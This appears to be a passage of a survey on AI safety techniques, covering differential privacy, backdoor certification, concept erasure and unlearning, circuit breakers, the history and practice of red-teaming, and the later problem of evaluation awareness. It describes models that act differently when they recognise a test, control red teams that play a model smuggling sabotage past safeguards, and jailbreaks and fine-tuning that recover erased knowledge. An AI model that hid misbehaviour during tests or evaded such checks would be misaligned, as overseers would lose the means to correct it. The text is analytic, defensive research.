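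To show that the standard can be met, they adapt the coin-flipping survey. The system gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose one answer could leak as much as 2.0, and the provider wants to keep the total below 0.2 over 20 independent questions. Each question may then leak 0.01 on average, so t has to be 0.005, and an honest user gets a real answer once in 200 tries. The provider could exempt questions that leak nothing, but it would first have to identify them.

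Glukhov and colleagues prove that any system that meets their standard has some loss of this kind. An honest user whose question is closely related to a dangerous one can't learn much more from the system than an attacker could. Dwork had noticed a similar difficulty in data analysis, where the analyst and the adversary are the same party. The sender of an encrypted message can give the key only to the intended reader, but a chatbot gives the same answer to a student and to a terrorist who asks the same question.

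This restatement fits the safety problem much better than a limit on single training records, because it measures what the attacker learns. It is still far from a working defence, because the provider would have to list the forbidden questions and their harmful answers, estimate what attackers already know, and stop one person from exceeding the limit of k questions by opening more accounts.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) returns to poisoning with a definition of neighbours designed for backdoors. A backdoor attacker first plants examples in the training data and later puts the trigger into an input. The group bound covers only the first step and PixelDP only the second. The 2026 paper pairs a training set with a test input, and two such pairs are neighbours if their training sets differ by at most R records and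 their inputs by at most a distance ρ.

The developer adds randomness at both stages, for example by training with DP-SGD and then adding noise to each test input. Combining the two guarantees without weakening them too much is difficult. A single pair (ε, δ) describes a random procedure only roughly, so the paper uses the procedure's whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. It then combines the profiles numerically into one for the entire process. If the leading label wins by a large enough margin, no attacker within both limits can change the answer.

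This approach uses the same noise more effectively than the simple kε calculation, and it describes the attacker properly. The experiments used only small images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. Extending the certificate to language models would require a meaningful measure of distance between texts, since a trigger phrase can be any length. It would also require a limit R large enough to cover the few hundred documents that Souly and colleagues needed.

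## Concept erasure: from gender bias to unsafe concepts

Concept erasure methods remove one kind of information, such as gender, from a model's representations, the lists of numbers that a model uses to encode words, images or documents. Unlike differential privacy, which limits the influence of single records, concept erasure targets widespread patterns. Researchers developed it for fairness, so that a classifier using those representations could not base its decisions on gender. Safety researchers now use related methods against dangerous knowledge and harmful requests.

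### A direction for gender

A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. In a good embedding, "man" minus "woman" is roughly equal to "king" minus "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found the title's analogy in a popular embedding trained on Google News. They imagined a search engine ranking two students' web pages that differ only in the names John and Mary. Because the embedding puts computing terms closer to male names, a search for a computer science student would rank John's page higher.

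Their remedy was to find a gender direction g, the main direction in which pairs such as "she" and "he" differ, and remove it from every word that has no gender by definition:

w ← w − (w · g) g.

"Queen" keeps its gender, but "nurse" ends up equally close to "he" and "she".

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender bias remained in word vectors after debiasing. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and used a standard algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. The vector for "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher",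 so a CV-screening program that used these vectors could still learn to prefer men.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations, but they defined a word's direct bias as its component along g. Their method sets that component to zero, so it was guaranteed a perfect score on this measure. Gonen and Goldberg noted that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. This failure occurred in the method's original field, without an attacker.

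### Removing every linear trace

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) learned the directions from data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier used, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, the accuracy of these classifiers had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

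After INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this and stated that the method does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. But the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than guessing, so gender can be recoverable even when one nonlinear classifier fails to recover it.

INLP also removes more than it has to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a 2022 paper by Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, showed that one well-chosen projection gives similar protection against linear classifiers. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then worked out exactly what such protection requires. Let X be the representation, and let Z be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Three conditions are equivalent:

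- No linear predictor a + b · X has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as squared error.
- The average of X is the same with and without the concept: E[X | Z = 1] = E[X | Z = 0].
- Every component of X has zero covariance with Z.

Equal averages are enough to prevent a linear predictor from beating one that gives everybody the same answer. With a convex loss, replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its group can't increase the expected loss. A linear predictor's average output for a group is its output for the group's average vector. Both groups have the same average vector, so the replacement gives everybody the same answer.

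LEACE makes the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that meets these conditions:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average vector, W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. To erase part of speech, which has 18 categories, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a language model's representation. INLP removed 360 and still left some information behind.

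### Zero covariance, perfect detection

Suppose a representation has a single feature X. If the concept is absent, X is 0. If it is present, X is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The average is 0 in both cases, so the covariance is zero and LEACE would leave the feature as it is. If the concept is present half the time, the expected squared error of a linear predictor is

E[(Z − a − bX)²] = 1/4 + (a − 1/2)² + b²/2.

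The error is smallest when a = 1/2 and b = 0, which means ignoring the feature and always guessing one half. But X² equals Z, so squaring the feature detects the concept every time.

A neural network doesn't even need to square it. A common type of artificial neuron passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. Two of these are enough, since

max(0, X) + max(0, −X) = |X| = Z.

The guarantee covers expected loss rather than the number of correct decisions, so it is also slightly narrower than "no linear predictor" suggests. A rule that predicts the concept is present whenever X is above 1/2 is right every time the concept is absent and half the time it is present. Its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

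### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

Belrose and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies, as represented by BERT, an early language model. Using LEACE to erase gender from the representations lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 between how often it correctly identified women's and men's professions. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

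The rebound may occur because the gap compares women and men within a profession, while LEACE equalises their average representations only across the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that gender could still be detectable among nurses even when it was hidden in the dataset as a whole. They adjusted INLP by training each classifier on people from a single profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the two kinds of protection conflict. In one of their cases, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for collapsed lungs. The hospital wants to hide which patients have a chest tube, since a tube reveals past treatment. But tubes are more common among patients with collapsed lungs, so the diagnosis is evidence that a patient has one.

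Suppose an eraser works perfectly within each diagnosis. The average vector is then m₁ for all patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for all others, with or without a tube. If a share π₁ of patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, and a share π₀ of patients without tubes, the averages for the two tube groups differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

LEACE requires this difference to be zero. Since π₁ and π₀ are not equal, m₁ and m₀ would have to be equal, and then no linear predictor could detect collapsed lungs either. To keep the representation useful to linear detectors, the hospital has to choose which kind of protection it wants.

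In the experiments, tube status was still detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE. An ordinary audit could have missed this, because an attack that did not use the diagnosis did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. A modified version, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It restored most of the diagnostic performance that linear detectors had lost under LEACE, and its leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. Both guarantees hold exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser, not for new patients.

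### Where the linear guarantee is enough

Defenders of linear erasure can reply that it takes little compute and provably works against linear classifiers. LEACE needs only averages and covariances, and it ran about 100 times faster than a gradient-based alternative. In many fairness applications the later classifier is linear, because the organisation that wants to be fair also chooses the classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend erasing gender just before a network's last layer, which is linear, and retraining only that layer, an arrangement in which nobody is trying to recover gender.

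This reply is right about predicting gender from the representation, but the classifier can still make more mistakes about one gender than the other, as the rebound in the biographies experiment shows. Fairness researchers had already found that removing one gender direction fails, that linear erasure leaves information nonlinear classifiers can use, and that equal averages do not ensure equal treatment.

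Belrose and colleagues also tried linear erasure inside deep networks, because networks seem to store many features linearly. They removed linear information about parts of speech before every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions made no difference. The model evidently relied on that information, but it had no chance to adapt to the removal. They left open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. They also conjectured that blocking every nonlinear method of reading the concept would damage the representation unless one knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

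### From gender to dangerous knowledge

Safety researchers often steer a model by adding a direction to its activations or removing one while it runs. They have used steering to change a model's tone or to suppress its awareness of being tested. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to delete a concept is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction.

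An early version of RMU, the method for unlearning weapons knowledge, also used a direction much like the one from "she" to "he". Li and colleagues subtracted the model's activations on "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those on "You are a novice at bioterrorism", then trained the model to shift its activations on dangerous text in that direction.

Li and colleagues also used the fairness researchers' test, training linear classifiers to read the answers to dangerous questions from the model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, and Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the method had not merely hidden the knowledge. But a linear classifier can miss information that the model's later layers, or an attacker, could extract by nonlinear means. Łucki and colleagues later recovered most of the knowledge from a model treated with RMU.

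### Circuit breakers

A model trained to refuse can still produce the harmful answer once a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the production of the answer itself. Let h(x) be the model's representation of a text x at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) the original model's representation. Training minimises

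c₁ · max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) + c₂ · ‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖,

where x is harmful text, x′ is harmless text, and c₁ and c₂ set the balance. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the representation of harmful text away from its original direction, so that the later layers can't use it. The second term protects harmless text, as in RMU. Zou and colleagues reasoned that every jailbreak has to lead through the same harmful representations, so the defence should not depend on the attack.

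O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim as erasing all linearly encoded information about harmful text, but the formula does not require this. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, and training replaces every harmful (a, b) with (−b, a). Each new vector is at right angles to the old one, so the first term is zero, but no information is lost. A linear classifier that worked before will work again once someone rotates its weights the same way. Real circuit breakers may destroy much more than this, but a low training loss can't show that they do.

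In the original tests, circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, and on a Mistral model from 76.7% to 9.8%. Scores on general abilities fell by less than 1%, but the Llama model refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. Protection against one type of harm also depended on whether the training examples included something similar, which is a problem if developers can't foresee every harm.

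Zou and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a classifier detected harmful activations, without changing the representations. On Llama, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against a linear classifier and 6.8% against a small neural network, at about the same false-alarm rate. This suggests that some of the signal is nonlinear, though the attackers in this test did not know about the classifiers.

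A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) contradicted the claim that the defence works against any attack. It reported a 100% attack success rate after a few simple changes to one of the original paper's attacks. That attack directly alters the vectors fed into the model, so it needs access to the weights. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later succeeded every time too.

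### What survives retraining

In the hospital example, the hospital keeps the original vectors and releases only the erased ones, so outsiders cannot recover information that is truly gone from the released copy. By contrast, a developer who publishes a model's weights gives outsiders the means to produce the representations themselves. They can delete the eraser if it is a separate step, or continue the training if the developer has trained it into the weights. The fairness methods were not designed for an attacker with this access, so this failure does come from using them for safety.

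*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined the problem in a small network where researchers can directly inspect how logical rules are encoded. Two common erasure methods left most of the encoding in place, and the erased rule became detectable again even after fine-tuning on data that did not include it. Another method, which transfers the permitted behaviour to a different network, resisted recovery much better when the fine-tuning data covered all the rules, but fine-tuning on the erased rule alone easily restored it.

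*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested erasure in full-sized language models on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. The researchers suspected that erased knowledge returned partly because most methods edit only a model's middle layers and leave its word embeddings, where debiasing research began, unchanged. They added a method called EMBER, which finds directions shared by small groups of related words, such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand", and subtracts them from those words' vectors. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept.

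They then fine-tuned the erased models on a few paragraphs about each concept. Llama-3.1-8B models treated with earlier methods returned to 70% to 76% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. With EMBER and a matching edit to the middle layers, accuracy returned only to 35%. The difference between methods is too large to be explained by the models learning answers afresh from the paragraphs, though they may have learned some that way. This attack is still mild compared with the 10,000 training steps that O'Brien and colleagues used against filtered models.

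### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Suslik and colleagues also asked about subjects related to the erased concept, such as other famous fantasy novels after erasing Harry Potter. The table shows accuracy before any retraining. SNMF is the matching edit to the middle layers, and CRISP trains the model to suppress features associated with the concept. The first row is a control in which they added random noise to the embeddings that EMBER edits.

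| Method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Erased concept, multiple choice | Related subjects, multiple choice | Related subjects, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 76.9% | 90.6% | 75.9% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 78.0% | 44.9% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% | 43.4% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 79.2% | 56.0% |
| SNMF | 43.8% | 75.1% | 53.2% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 76.4% | 56.1% |

RMU looks best in the first column, but the model lost much of its ability to answer open-ended questions about related subjects. This damage was less visible on multiple-choice questions. EMBER reduced the damage from the other two methods, though a good deal remained. Li and colleagues had seen something similar in their own tests, where the model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost its knowledge of introductory virology.

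Gender is an easier target than most safety concepts because researchers can label thousands of examples and the labels usually stay the same from one dataset to the next. Toxicity is a harder target. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* found that an approach like RMU reduced toxic output by only 2% to 3%. The linear direction that best identifies toxic text changes from layer to layer, so the paper used a separate direction for each of nine layers and achieved reductions of 6% to 24%. The paper's method for removing dangerous knowledge did badly on one of its four models, Llama-3.1-8B, which received a combined score of 0.00. Under the scoring formula, this means that the model's general knowledge had fallen to about the level of guessing.

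### Erasers for nonlinear readers

Some fairness researchers no longer assume a linear reader. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to match the whole distribution of representations across groups, not just the averages. In the example with 0 and ±1, this would remove the difference that squaring reveals. The concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, but keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information.

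*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested whether three kinds of nonlinear classifier could recover gender from biographies after it had been erased. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time, and all three classifiers scored within 0.6 to 3.1 points of that. They still identified the profession 73% to 75% of the time. On a dataset of dialects, the classifiers did up to about seven points better than chance.

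These results make Belrose and colleagues' conjecture seem less discouraging in practice, but they don't refute it, because they cover only three kinds of classifier. The method may suit a company that hosts its own model and wants to keep a concept from reaching the later layers. It has not been tested against an attacker who can retrain the layers that produce the representation.

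## Red-teaming: from attacking an organisation to prompting a model

A red team is a group that attacks its own side's system, with permission, to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Red-teaming tests whether a model's safeguards work without changing the model, unlike unlearning or concept erasure. Armies developed it to plan for war, security engineers adapted it to computer networks, and AI companies now use it on language models, mostly by typing prompts.

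### From war games to computer networks

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from the game to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams whose job included challenging their own side's assumptions.

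The National Security Agency (NSA) brought the practice to computers in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems. In a 1997 exercise, an NSA team acting as hostile states gained full administrative access to more than 36 government networks, using hacking software publicly available on the internet. Security firms later added physical break-ins and attempts to deceive employees. These additions distinguish a red-team test from an ordinary penetration test, which usually looks for technical flaws in a single system.

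### A cyber engagement from start to finish

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's guide to testing banks and other financial firms, describes the modern procedure in detail.

The bank first agrees on an objective. It lists the functions, normally no more than ten, whose failure would seriously damage it, and the systems that support each one. For every system, it sets at least one "flag" for the testers to capture, such as access to confidential data.

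The rules of engagement forbid the testers from destroying equipment, going beyond the agreed systems, or threatening or bribing employees. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, and it can stop the attack at any time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) made a similar procedure law for selected financial firms. It explains that the test is kept secret because security staff who knew about it would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

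A separate intelligence firm then studies which criminals or states might target the bank and how they operate. The testers use this research to build scenarios that imitate those attackers, and they attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Real attackers may have more time and don't have to obey the law, so the bank can give stuck testers a "leg-up", such as an account on its internal network.

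Within four weeks of the attack, the testers report which flags they captured, which routes worked and why. The bank's defenders write their own report on what they noticed, and the two teams replay the attack together. The bank then draws up a repair plan that addresses the cause of each weakness and names the people responsible for fixing it. The tests have no pass or fail, and the ECB describes them as snapshots. They normally take place every three years.

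Some standards also require a retest. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires a company to correct the exploitable flaws that a penetration test finds and then repeat the test to verify the corrections (requirement 11.4.4, reproduced by WithPCI).

In one such test in 2023, a red team from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attacked a large federal agency without warning its defenders. The team got in through a web server that lacked an available security patch and, separately, through an employee who fell for a fraudulent email. It found a former employee's file of passwords on an open network drive, including two that nobody had changed in more than eight years. The passwords helped the team take over the agency's entire Windows network, and it then entered a partner organisation's network too. A bug in the team's software also sent out eight gigabytes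 of data in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it.

The defenders never detected CISA's team during this phase. The team then spent three months helping them improve. The team's success depended very little on clever technical attacks. The agency had old passwords, poor records of network activity and a slow bureaucracy, which took over two weeks to install the missing patch after the team reported it.

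### Prompting in place of hacking

Anthropic ran one of the first large red-teaming exercises on language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers try to talk models into harmful behaviour, and published 38,961 of the attempts. Across the three model sizes they compared, larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The other types of model tested showed no such trend.

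In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. In October, CSET reported that the challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a made-up credit card number. Some experts thought this was closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming, because participants only prompted the models and didn't break into anything.

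Companies now combine this kind of open testing with testing by specialists, such as biologists who check whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and with automated attacks. CSET examined 23 software tools for red-teaming, 18 of which can test a model directly. Garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, runs a fixed collection of attacks. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives testers a framework for writing their own. PyRIT uses other AI systems to attack the target. More than half of the tools use a model to judge whether the attack worked. CSET found no tool with explicit support for human judges, and nothing in the documentation about how reliable the automatic judges are.

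A tester using a fixed collection no longer adapts to the target, though adapting was the reason for having a red team. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automation has blurred the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. It also cites Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a qualitative step that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

Red-teaming appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and governments have written it into law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. In the United States, a 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report red-team results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Act does not itself set a procedure like the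 one for banks, which has a minimum duration, requires secrecy and needs an official to approve the plan. Two developers could therefore do very different amounts of work and both report that they had red-teamed a model.

### What counts as a captured flag

Most targets in AI red-teaming are vaguer than those in a bank's security test, where the testers either reach the payment system or don't. The fake credit card number at DEF CON was an exception, since the model either revealed it or kept it secret. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, describes the usual aim as covering a system's whole "harm surface" and concedes that the practice has no coherent theory behind it.

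Someone therefore has to decide what counts as harm before testers can look for it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) studied how practitioners make this decision. They make it when they decide what red-teaming is for, when they sort behaviours into risk categories to build a dataset of attacks, and again when they evaluate that dataset. A harm they leave out at the start will probably never appear in the results. Majumdar and colleagues add that most testing is in English and that few of the employees who do it have much training in linguistics, history, law or ethics.

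The first inherited assumption, that the asset is clearly defined, thus holds for some AI risks but not others. A developer can define a flag for leaking a password or for giving the steps to make a particular toxin. Defining one for worsening a user's depression over several months is much harder. CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop about AI testing, suggests that for some products, testers list the few things a model may do and check whether it ever does anything else. This could suit an airline's booking assistant, but it would be difficult for a general-purpose chatbot.

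### Harm without an outside attacker

Cyber red teams usually start from outside the organisation, but the field does not always assume an outside attacker. A dishonest employee can do as much damage as an intruder, and testers can be given access, known as a leg-up, that lets them start from the inside.

AI systems can cause harm without an attacker. In one of CSET's examples, a chatbot gives false legal advice to a user who has no legal training and is not trying to trick it. The user acts on the advice and a court fines them. A red-teamer who tries to defeat the chatbot's safeguards may never ask the kind of ordinary, badly informed question that causes this harm. Participants at CSET's workshop generally agreed that red-teaming uses adversarial methods, but other researchers and testers think it need not always imitate an adversary.

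The model can also be the adversary. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that this differs substantially from existing threat models in cybersecurity, because the software itself is the threat. They see a parallel with insider threats and cite research on AI control, in which a red team plays an untrustworthy model and tries to get sabotage past the safeguards around it. This is a sensible way to restate the old assumption, since the team still imitates an adversary but attacks from the model's position instead of the user's.

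Ordinary prompting does not do this, so it reveals little about misalignment. A test is also harder to keep secret from a model than from a bank's staff, because the model reads every prompt in it and may recognise that it is being tested.

### Flaws without a patch

The cyber procedure ends with a repair and a retest because most software flaws can be fixed. A programmer corrects a few lines of code, and the same attack no longer works. But many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, as the long effort to defend models against adversarial examples shows. Developers can train a model to refuse the jailbreaks that a red team found, but the model often remains vulnerable to new ones.

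Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has permanent flaws too. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix. BGP, the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks, is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They also recommend that testers record each general type of attack separately from its specific instances, so that a developer who blocks one prompt does not mark the whole type as solved.

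This is good advice, but it implies that the assumption fails for many of the flaws that AI red teams find. Spectre is a notable exception to the assumption in cybersecurity, but jailbreaks are typical findings in AI red-teaming. The assumption's failure also means that if testers retry the same prompts and the model refuses them all, they have shown only that it refuses those prompts. They need to attack the repaired model afresh. CSET suggests comparing the prompts that break successive versions by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. This might help developers see whether their repairs are making attacks harder.

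Disclosure also becomes harder. Security researchers normally report a flaw privately, wait for the company to fix it, and then publish. If there is no fix, publication may mainly help attackers. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But secrecy can leave other companies unaware of the same flaw in their own models. Sinha and colleagues describe a way to extract training data from a chatbot. The discoverers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

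### The model and everything around it

CISA's team took over the Windows network by tricking an employee with a fraudulent email and exploiting an old file of passwords and a server shared by administrators with different levels of access. Testing any one of these weaknesses alone would have missed how the team combined them. AI red teams mostly test the model alone. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning a system for weak points or attacking the ordinary software around the model. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component.

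A real attacker will use the weakest part of a system. An assistant that reads email depends on a mail server, user accounts and permissions as well as a language model, and these can each be safe on their own but unsafe in combination. Conversely, a model that often obeys malicious instructions may do little damage if the software around it can't send data outside the company. Testing only the model would make the first system look safer than it is and the second more dangerous than it is.

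Misuse also depends on things outside the developer's control. CSET gives the example of a hacker who uses a language model to plan an attack. How much the model helps depends on the hacker's skill, how they use the model, and the network they are attacking. Red-teamers might learn something about the first two by testing the model, but not about the third. Jailbreak research often has a similar gap, since a tester may record a dangerous answer without checking whether the attacker could have found the same information with a web search.

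AI companies choose this narrow focus and can widen it. In 2023 Google described red-team attacks that included stealing a model and planting a backdoor in one, and NVIDIA described tests across the whole process of developing a model. Cyber teams also leave gaps. Their ordinary assessments rarely test routes between partner organisations like the one CISA's team used, partly because of who owns the networks and what the legal agreements allow. AI developers could restore this assumption more easily than the other three inherited assumptions.

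### How far the cyber analogy goes

Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a branch of cyber red-teaming. Cybersecurity already has rules of engagement, methods for describing realistic attackers, procedures for reporting flaws, and well-maintained tools. They argue that AI testers would find it easier and cheaper to extend these than to invent their own. Doing so would also help outside researchers, who can break a model provider's terms of use by testing its product in good faith. Cyber teams would benefit too, because the organisations they test increasingly use AI. These teams have adapted before, when companies began using the internet and later cloud computing.

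Opponents of this view think AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward programmes for people who find them. They worry that the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

Critics concerned with social harms go further. One study, based partly on the DEF CON exercise and quoted in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, concludes that red-teaming "cannot effectively assess and mitigate the harms" of AI in human settings. For example, a model might give slightly worse career advice to women than to men. No single answer would look like a failure, so no tester could capture a flag. The harm would appear only when many answers were compared, or in people's later lives.

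Majumdar and colleagues agree with parts of both positions. They want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity's decades of experience, but acknowledge that its practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on the people who use them. They also think both fields have narrowed red-teaming from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for ways to break things. A red team in the older military sense would start before anyone built the system, and might ask whether the problem needed AI at all.

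The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different harms in mind. For stolen data, hijacked assistants and help with weapons, there is an attacker to imitate, and the cyber procedure fits well. For false advice or gradual effects on mental health, imitating an attacker adds little, and developers would learn more from studies of ordinary users. Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend that teams consult psychologists and sociologists about such harms. Some of the cyber procedure is still useful for these harms, because a clear scope, a written report and a named person who must respond to it don't depend on there being an attacker.

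### Ten thousand clean trials

A red team can establish that a model has a flaw, but not that no flaws remain. If a tester gets a model to explain how to produce a nerve agent, and an expert confirms that the explanation would work, the model has a flaw no matter how many other prompts it answers safely. CSET warns that people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards, although the exercise is only meant to measure how safe it is.

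Even an ideal statistical test proves less than one might expect. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 uses at random from everything people will do with a model, and it fails in none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^10,000.

The chance of a clean result is 5% when the failure rate p is about 0.03%. At any higher rate, a clean result would be less likely than that, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. In general, the limit is about 3/n for n clean trials. But a popular model might handle 100 million uses, and a rate of 0.03% would allow 30,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in 100 million uses, the tester would need about 300 million clean trials.

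The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent all the ways people use the model, and that the tester recognises every failure. The limit rises quickly if any of these assumptions is false.

| What the 10,000 clean results consist of | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random uses, judged perfectly | 0.03% | 30,000 |
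| The same, but the judge misses half of all failures | 0.06% | 60,000 |
| 100 random prompts in 100 versions each, where all versions of a prompt get the same result | 3% | 3 million |
| Independent random uses that leave out 5% of real use, such as some languages | 5% | 5 million |

Red-team attempts do not meet these conditions, so even the limits in the table don't apply to them. Testers choose prompts they expect to work, and they choose each one in light of the last. A failure rate of 1% among such prompts therefore doesn't mean that 1% of ordinary uses will fail. A rate of zero doesn't put any particular limit on failures in use, and it gives no assurance against an attacker who tries something the testers did not think of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that flaws often escape detection, especially when red teams have limited access or resources, and that results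 depend on the team's members, its instructions and the number of attack rounds.

A clean result is still evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and the red team finds nothing. If the team had a 90% chance of finding it, the developer should now put the probability of a flaw at about 9%. If the team had only a 20% chance, the probability is still about 44%.

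Developers rarely know this figure, but they can learn something about it. CSET suggests that tests of a model's safeguards might always include a version of the model without them. If the testers can't get dangerous answers from the unprotected model either, their failure against the protected one is almost no evidence about the safeguards. If they succeed easily against the unprotected model and fail against the protected one, the safeguards probably provide some protection, at least against attackers with the same skills, time and access.

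## Behavioural testing when the model may recognise the test

A clean test result is evidence about a system's later behaviour only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Software testers can usually take this for granted. A payroll program follows the same instructions for a tester's sample timesheets as it does for real ones. Researchers who test classifiers rely on the same assumption. They count errors on labelled images held out of training and expect a similar error rate in use. They know the estimate will be off if the images in use are different, but a classifier doesn't get better at reading an image because a researcher supplied it.

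Ordinary software can behave differently during a test if someone programs it to. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

A language model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to. Models learn from text that includes a great deal about AI testing, and test scenarios often look artificial. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested evaluation awareness. If safety training mostly rewards good behaviour in artificial-looking situations, a model may learn to behave well in those and less well elsewhere. A misaligned model capable of planning would have another reason to behave well in tests, because developers retrain models that fail.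 In both cases the harm comes from the model being tested, unlike in red-teaming by outside attackers.

### What testers measure

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of real cases, recognises a test with probability r, and behaves well whenever it does. Testers will then measure a misbehaviour rate of

(1 − r)p.

If p is 1% and r is 80%, they see 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate.

Running more tests does not correct this. Ten thousand clean trials would otherwise give a limit of 0.03%, but the limit rises to 0.15% if the model recognises 80% of tests, and to 3% if it recognises 99%. Testers who don't know what share of tests the model recognises can't tell which limit applies.

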